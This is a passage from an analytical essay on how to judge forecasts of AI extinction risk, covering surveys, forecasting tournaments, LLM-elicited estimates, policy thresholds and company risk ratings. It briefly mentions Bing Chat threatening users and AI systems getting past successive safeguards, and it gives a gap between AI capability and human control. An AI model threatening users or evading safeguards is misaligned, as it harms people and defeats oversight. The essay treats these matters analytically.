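| Portfolio | AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
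| titotal | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| titotal | Subject experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies are largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and "existential" for harm that humanity never recovers from. A recent forecasting survey asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18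 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But their examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

The superforecasters' 0.38%, the researchers' 5% and the 272 experts' "more than 10%" answer different questions, so a person could accept all three without contradicting herself. Newspapers that present such figures as rival answers to one question are mistaken.

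The claim that the risk is 10% is also different from the claim that the typical AI researcher thinks it is 10%. Even a perfect survey would establish only the second. The 2024 survey may not establish it, because only about 10% of the people invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

### Waiting for the outcome

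If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. As long as people survive, an estimate with no time limit can't be proven wrong, because the disaster could still happen. "Permanent" disempowerment would also be hard to confirm, since people who had lost control might still regain it.

Adding a date to a risk estimate makes it only somewhat easier to test. Considering only the risk from AI, the superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. If people are still around then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who thought the two estimates equally credible in 2022 would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure. Survival would be stronger evidence against a forecaster who had put the risk at 70%, by a factor of more than three. Waiting until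 2100 would therefore test extreme estimates to some extent, but it would hardly separate a risk of 0.38% from one of 3%, although the second is nearly eight times the first.

### What would make 5% true

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave members of the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. titotal concludes that at least one of these figures must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

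Judging an AI risk estimate as true or false seems right, but it assumes that a correct answer exists. AI will either cause extinction by 2100 or not, and neither outcome would show whether an estimate of 2% was correct.

The correct estimate of extinction risk from AI might be an objective chance, meaning a tendency in the world itself. An atom with a half-life of an hour has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, whatever anybody believes. If the future of AI is undetermined in the same way, there may be an objective chance of extinction, and an estimate is true if it matches that chance. But nobody can rerun the century to measure it. If the world is deterministic, the chance is already 0 or 1, and nearly every answer in the surveys is false.

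An objective chance could also change as people act. A treaty might lower it and a careless company might raise it, so estimates of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 could both have been true. Frightening forecasts might even lower the chance by leading governments to restrict the technology. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some optimistic forecasters are already counting on such restrictions. If so, they may agree with some of the pessimists about how dangerous unrestricted AI would be.

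Most people who estimate AI risk probably mean how strongly the evidence supports the claim that AI will cause a disaster. When a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, it is already heads or tails, but 50% confidence in heads is still right for anyone who hasn't looked, and 90% is a mistake. On this view, an estimate of 5% is true if a reasonable person with the available evidence would be 5% confident of disaster.

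Some mistakes of this kind are easy to find. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows very little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so geologists can already tell Ed that his figure is about 700 times too high.

AI risk has no geological record to draw on, and the available evidence may not support a single estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether two people can reasonably hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence. If they can, the evidence could at most establish a range of permissible answers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton seems to have something like this in mind. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that a 10%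 chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are consistent if the evidence permits 10% but might also permit 2% or 30%.

A more practical proposal is to call a probability right if it comes from a well-calibrated forecaster, since outsiders can check her record. But calibration doesn't determine a single number either. In the frost example, a forecast of 27.5% every night would be as well calibrated as one of 5% on cloudy nights and 50% on clear ones. Outsiders would also have to judge the forecaster on her record in other subjects, because nobody has a history of forecasting human extinctions.

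The claim that AI will cause extinction by a given date is either true or false, and a probability estimate only measures how far to believe it. It seems most useful here to call such an estimate true if the evidence supports it. This meaning lets people criticise an estimate now, and it explains why a forecaster's record is relevant, since a good record is some evidence that she weighs evidence well.

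### The record so far

The 2022 tournament is the best source on how well the people who made some of these estimates forecast other things. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran it with 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October of that year and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The institute briefly announced the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the details. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

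Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
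| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but doing it four times in a row is suspicious. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results weren't independent, since one surprise about language models could have produced them all. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

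On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The typical participant easily beat the educated public but did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

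People can also begin to check forecasts from the researchers in the 2023 survey. They thought AI would take 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) says that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If the proof holds up, the forecast would have erred in the same direction as the tournament's, but it wouldn't be refuted, because an even chance in 27 years allows some chance of success in three.

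The survey also contains contradictions that can be found without waiting for the forecast dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of doing so in every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the 2024 round they were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues accept that effects like this count against the accuracy of the forecasts, but defend them as educated guesses from people who know the technology, to be used along with other evidence.

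The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from a standing panel and measures their accuracy over time. This is a better design than a single survey, but some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, nobody will learn whether 25% was a good estimate. If two more democracies do become authoritarian, people will still argue about whether AI contributed.

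### From test scores to extinction

The experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, nearly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts were also less surprised by AI progress, but this does not by itself show that their extinction estimate is closer to the truth.

The tournament's data don't support this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

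This test might fail to find the better forecasters of extinction even if they exist. It had only thirty-eight questions, and just some of them concerned AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which is partly why the rule of assuming no change did so well. Success on such questions is weak evidence of how well someone would foresee a sudden break with the past. The result means that short-run accuracy can't yet help anyone choose between the long-run estimates, though some of them may still be better than others.

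A better test might not help much either, because fast progress in AI is only one part of an argument that AI could cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits one version of that argument into steps. Before there is a civilization-scale catastrophe, a hazard that AI has created must have serious effects, the effects must spread widely, and attempts to stop them must fail. Even then, survivors in different places might adapt, so anyone making the argument also has to explain why nobody would. A high score in mathematics is evidence about the early steps at most. An expert who correctly predicted the Olympiad result may know no more than anyone else about whether people on remote islands would survive.

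The next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it will be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but it won't be evidence about the later steps.

### Agreement among 241 language models

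Because there is so little record to judge the estimates by, people may rely on agreement among forecasters instead. Combining many forecasts did improve accuracy in the tournament, because people make different mistakes and some of them cancel out. Combining forecasts helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'.

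If the 241 models were independent experts, the margin of error on their average answer would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, since the standard deviation of their answers is 4.6 points. That margin is not a believable measure of how precisely the risk from AI is known, because the models are not independent. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Another model's answer therefore mostly repeats the same information rather than adding an independent opinion.

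Kauk says the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably echo the training data. He leaves open the possibility that more capable models have some real insight into what such systems can do. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% near the top. But a more capable model might also be better at reproducing what experts have written, and the average researcher's answer was above 10% in both surveys. Newer models' estimates are closer together than those of older models but no higher, which shared training data would also explain. Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes, which would be a much better test than asking more models.

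People also copy one another's estimates. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's rough guess of 5% could become the respectable answer in a community because everyone else would use it as a starting point. Confidence is no better a guide to accuracy than agreement is. After the talk and discussion at Harvard, which lasted about an hour, 29 of the 89 people gave a higher estimate and 6 a lower one, and the audience's average confidence also rose. They may have heard good arguments, which would be a proper reason to change their minds, but none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

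### Better and worse support

Even unreliable estimates of AI risk are still claims, and people can show that some are badly supported without waiting until 2100. titotal comes close to seeing the estimates as just expressions of mood, and thinks they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they are too unreliable to guide policy.

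titotal's own examples are a good demonstration. One of them starts from a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a chance of 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. The data cover attacks over about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the line on the graph bends down very slightly, the answer becomes a thousand times smaller. So the figure has almost no support, however carefully somebody counted the attacks.

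Another example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiply to a little under 2%. The likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, although a candidate who survives one is often strong enough to survive the next. A critic could have pointed this out before anyone voted. If surviving the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each later one to 80%, his overall chance would have been about 16%.

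The same criticism applies to arguments about AI that multiply probabilities. A system that gets past one safeguard is probably more likely than average to get past the next, so treating the safeguards as independent would make the risk look too small. An argument that goes straight from impressive test scores to extinction leaves steps out, which makes the risk look too large. Someone who thinks risk estimates are only inputs to a decision, neither true nor false, would find it hard to explain why either is a mistake.

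Some forecasts behind the estimates will also prove wrong, perhaps soon. Many arguments for a high risk include an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published an update to its forecasts in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Klainerman, by contrast, thinks that humans will keep making the major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future, because no system has shown that it can invent new concepts or sustain its own improvement.

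They can't both be right about 2027. If there is no explosion that year, people whose high risk estimates relied on an early one should lower them. If there is one, Klainerman's argument will have failed, and so will any low estimate that relied on it.

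## AI risk estimates judged as inputs to decisions

A legislator who has to vote this year on a licensing scheme for large AI systems can't wait until 2100 to learn whose risk estimate was best. She needs to know whether the estimates are good enough for her vote. A weakly supported estimate isn't necessarily useless to her, since the first town's council built the right dyke with a poor forecast.

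### Evidence and public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They raise one objection about evidence and another about democracy, and either could be right without the other.

The complaint about evidence starts from the ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic. One way is to point to similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these comparisons are little help in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory. Physics lets astronomers extrapolate from the thousands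 of small asteroid impacts they have seen to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

That leaves her own judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor say these estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

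Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government must be able to explain its policies to the people they affect. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly is limiting people's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should not do so based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using AI risk forecasts for their own decisions.

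An estimate can be reliable and still fail this test, because a forecaster with a superb record might be unable to explain her figure. But the test is harder to pass than it looks, because leaving AI unrestricted also exposes people to a risk, and reasonable people dispute that this risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that forecasts are too low. Placing the burden there is a respectable political principle, but it is also a choice about which mistake to risk, so it doesn't follow from the poor quality of the evidence.

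### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct probability, and a rival does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show that the rival is worse by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score.

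These figures apply when the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck with the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough by either score. If all the questions concern events with a chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. Someone who gives 1% to independent events whose real chance is one in a million will look wrong after about 300 of them, because if 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none had happened.

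Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable in principle, but few forecasters have answered 300 questions about rare disasters, and those questions would not be about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year. This is the strongest part of their complaint about evidence, and it doesn't depend on the trillion forecasts.

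Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Because the logarithmic score so severely penalizes giving zero probability to something that then happens, they think an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of her range. Her best choice is actually the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 3.4%, some 34 times the middle value. They suggest that the middle value may better express what she believes.

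When the size of a risk is uncertain, the right number for a decision is usually the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. A council that wants to keep its expected losses down has to count the possibility that the risk is 10%, even if it thinks the risk is more likely to be much smaller. An estimate that looks inflated as a statement of belief can therefore be correct as an input to a decision, provided that the person making it has some reason to take the 10% seriously.

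### Probabilities and vague words

People who defend forecasting reply that officials estimate risks whether or not anybody writes down a number. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has made an estimate, and her readers may understand the word very differently than she does. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, and they take it as a sign that people misunderstand probabilities. The example also supports the case for forecasting, because without Khan's number nobody would have noticed how far her optimism was from theirs.

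Numbers also help people find contradictions in their own views. A sceptic might put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. He might also give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise his extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Together, the last two estimates imply a one in 100,000 chance that the attack happens and extinction follows, which is ten times the chance he gives to extinction overall.

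Another advantage is that people can watch estimates change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters had plenty of news about Russian troops, but there may be no equivalent news about extinction risk. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they were rewarded for persuading others.

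Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer-term outcomes, such as test scores or effects on jobs, but even these can be unhelpful. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

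### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor end by advising governments not to restrict AI development. They consider such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The objection seems right, because "likely to increase" the risk is a claim about the same probability that they consider unknowable.

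Their better advice is that governments should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader adds that the policies should do some good if the risk is high. Otherwise an official could follow the advice by choosing measures that help only if the risk is low.

A second reader raises a problem about what the estimates include. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so an estimate of the danger that counts their efforts is lower than one that doesn't. An official who cancelled the deflection programme because of the lower figure would be making a serious mistake. It is easy to leave human efforts out of an asteroid estimate but not out of an AI estimate, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. The legislator needs an estimate of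 the difference her licensing scheme would make.

### Setting the threshold first

One remedy is to work out the probability at which the decision would change before asking for estimates. If all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, analysts can stop. Otherwise, they can split the question into parts, such as how fast AI will improve and how well safeguards will work, and study the parts that might change the decision.

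The table applies this to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The costs are invented, and the loss from the disaster is set at 100.

| Cost of the measure | Share of disasters it prevents | Threshold | Median (5%) | Mean (16.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1% | Act | Act |
| 1 | One in ten | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| 10 | All | 10% | Don't act | Act |
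| 10 | Half | 20% | Don't act | Don't act |

The difference between the median and the mean doesn't affect the legislator's vote if her threshold is 1%, but it decides her vote if the threshold is 10%. The measures in the first two rows cost the same, so they differ only in how well they work, which the survey did not cover. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no estimate of the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

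When the median and mean of the risk estimates differ, a policymaker has to choose between them. If she gives every respondent equal weight, the mean is the natural choice, since she wants the average chance of disaster. But if one researcher in ten said 90%, those answers alone would contribute 9 percentage points to the mean. She can use a threshold to see that such a minority matters to her vote, but not to determine whether the minority is right.

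Setting the threshold also means putting a value on the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count extinction as an unimaginably large loss because it would prevent the existence of everyone who might otherwise have lived. The threshold then falls almost to zero, and almost any estimate, however flimsy, justifies almost any measure. Their warning is a good one, but it concerns the value more than the probability, and people can argue about the value openly once someone has written it down.

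### Grading methods and building models

Long before the argument about AI reached legislators, researchers had tried to judge estimates of catastrophe by their usefulness as well as their rigour. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) graded the methods on their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, their ease of use for researchers with few resources, and their usefulness for communication and policy. They drew on 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and concluded that no single method was best.

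The four criteria do not include accuracy, presumably because nobody can compare the estimates with outcomes. Rigour is the nearest substitute. The criteria need separate scores for the same reason as those in Funtowicz and Ravetz's pedigree table did. For example, a survey is cheap and yields a number that journalists can quote, but neither makes the number more likely to be right.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, that better analyses will need large investments, and that researchers should design them to support decisions. He also argued that nobody can quantify the probability without considering how severe the catastrophe would be. For example, a 5% chance of killing a tenth of the world's population and a 0.5% chance of killing everyone both come to about 40 million expected deaths.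 A government might still prepare for them differently, since food stores and spare power stations help only if there are survivors. Beard and colleagues accepted that more rigour tends to mean less accessibility, but thought the field could easily improve on both. They also noted that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can contain value judgements.

Some recent work tries to help with decisions without producing a final probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to evaluate, monitor and stop them. It even gives a formula:

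G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

C<sub>AI</sub> stands for the systems' capabilities at time t and C<sub>control</sub> for people's capacity to control them. Neither has an agreed unit, so the paper treats the formula as shorthand and calculates no value. A widening gap doesn't prove that the controls are inadequate, because they may have started with a wide margin.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps that could each be blocked is more useful than estimating the total risk. If the risk from one pathway is the chance of a hazard, multiplied by the chance that it then spreads, and so on, halving the chance that it spreads halves the risk from that pathway. This is true whether the total is 10% or 0.001%, so a regulator can compare two safeguards on the same pathway without knowing the total. She needs at least a rough total to decide whether the better safeguard is worth a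 billion dollars, and she has to check that blocking one pathway doesn't leave an easier one open.

### How much evidence AI policy should require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

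*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both as part of a broad coalition and argues that the coalition's standard would lead governments to neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Another reason is that a good record can mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes alone can't rule out a failure rate of one in four, since a shuttle that dangerous would get through nine flights about 8% of the time.

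Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States met only one, by having a government institute for AI safety.

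Decision theory supports reporting rules up to a point. Suppose restricting AI would cost 10 and prevent a loss of 100, and officials think the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. The average is 8%, which is below the 10% at which a restriction becomes worthwhile, so they leave AI unrestricted and expect to lose 8. If a reporting rule let them find out which figure was right, they would do nothing at 2% and restrict at 14%, for an average cost of (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The rule would therefore be worth up to 2, even though it prevents no harm itself.

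If the possible figures were 1% and 5%, the reports would have no value for this decision because they wouldn't change it. To be useful, the reports also have to be honest and arrive before the disaster. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about staff putting dangers in writing. This is a good argument for making the documents compulsory, but also a reason to expect them to be bland.

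The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also called for registration, evaluation and incident reporting, and complain mainly that it gave regulators no particular role in these. The larger disagreement is about expensive restrictions. These can be justified without strong evidence if the possible loss is large enough. For example, a measure that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 10,000 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. Someone who demands strong evidence before any costly restriction has to argue that the possible loss is not that large, or that the restriction would not prevent much of it.

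Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had links to companies that the article did not disclose. Funtowicz and Ravetz would treat this as a question about the authors. The undisclosed links are a reason to check whether the article left anything out, but its argument could still be sound.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence, which includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms. This answers those who would wait for a disaster before regulating. But a simulation of a system nobody has built is another model that nobody can test. Adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave, are better evidence because the system can fail them.

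Much of the evidence that reaches regulators comes from people with an interest in the outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence in public comments on US federal AI policy and whether it varies with commenters' affiliations. One concern behind the study is "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A high standard of evidence could make this worse, since large companies can best afford to meet it.

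### Risk levels assigned as a precaution

Companies also have to act before the evidence is conclusive. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, a level that requires stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not claim to have proved that either system was that capable.

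This looks like acceptance without belief. OpenAI adopted a premise to choose safeguards, much as the regulator treated a dye as harmful when she thought it was probably harmless. The choice can be sensible. If going without the extra safeguards on a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as the burden of using them, a company should use them whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. A company that was 90% sure its model was harmless should therefore still use them.

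The label shows outsiders only that the company thought the chance that the model is highly dangerous was above some threshold. Unless the company publishes that threshold, a reader can't tell whether it thought the chance was 5% or was nearly certain. A journalist who reports that the model *is* highly dangerous is presenting the company's premise as a finding. Whether the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon is a question of fact that the label doesn't settle.

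In Cohen's example, a defence lawyer accepts her client's innocence without believing it, but a prosecutor argues the opposite and a jury decides. OpenAI, by contrast, writes its own risk scale and assigns the levels itself. Outside testers may contribute, but according to Casper and colleagues, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 fully required an independent risk assessment.

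Rating a dangerous model below "High" is more worrying than rating a model "High" as a precaution. A "High" rating may bring the company some publicity for having such a powerful product, but the safeguards are a burden, so it has a stronger motive to leave a dangerous model at a lower level. A company can also accept that a model is safe without believing it, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

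Outsiders could check a long series of a company's decisions about which models to label dangerous. If the company applies the label whenever it puts the chance of danger above 5%, more than one in twenty of the labelled models should turn out to be dangerous, and fewer than one in twenty of the others. The rate among the unlabelled models matters more for safety. To check it, somebody would have to keep testing models that the company had already passed, and the company would have to publish its threshold in advance.

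### A post-normal code for safety research

The shortage of outside checks extends to research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten AI safety papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case results. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the share of papers across the field with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

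Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures, keep a register of what they don't know, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. The full code would apply only to claims used to justify releasing or governing a system. Researchers could withhold dangerous details if a committee with named members approved and publicly recorded the decision. A lottery would choose some claims for outside verification. The code aims to make claims auditable, so that outsiders can reconstruct and contest them, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

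He describes the code as a way of putting post-normal science into practice, with public audits and community critique serving as the extended peer community. The code only partly fits that description. He wants affected communities to be able to contest safety claims, as Funtowicz and Ravetz would, but his required checks mostly concern whether a claim is right and seldom whose purpose it serves. He also starts from the view that knowledge comes from methods that reliably lead to the truth. Someone who regards truth as the proper standard could adopt nearly all of the code.

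Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. He writes that scores for independent verification and uncertainty accounting were near zero in every group of papers. In his table, uncertainty accounting scores zero in all four groups, but verification gets partial credit in three of them and averages about 0.6.

His code helps least when someone has to make a decision. He would treat any non-zero chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until researchers had exhaustively analysed and reduced it. But no system has a zero chance, and he accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the failure rate of a general-purpose system. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he declines to set a figure for AI because the data to support one don't exist. Even with a perfectly documented safety claim, a regulator would still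 have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.
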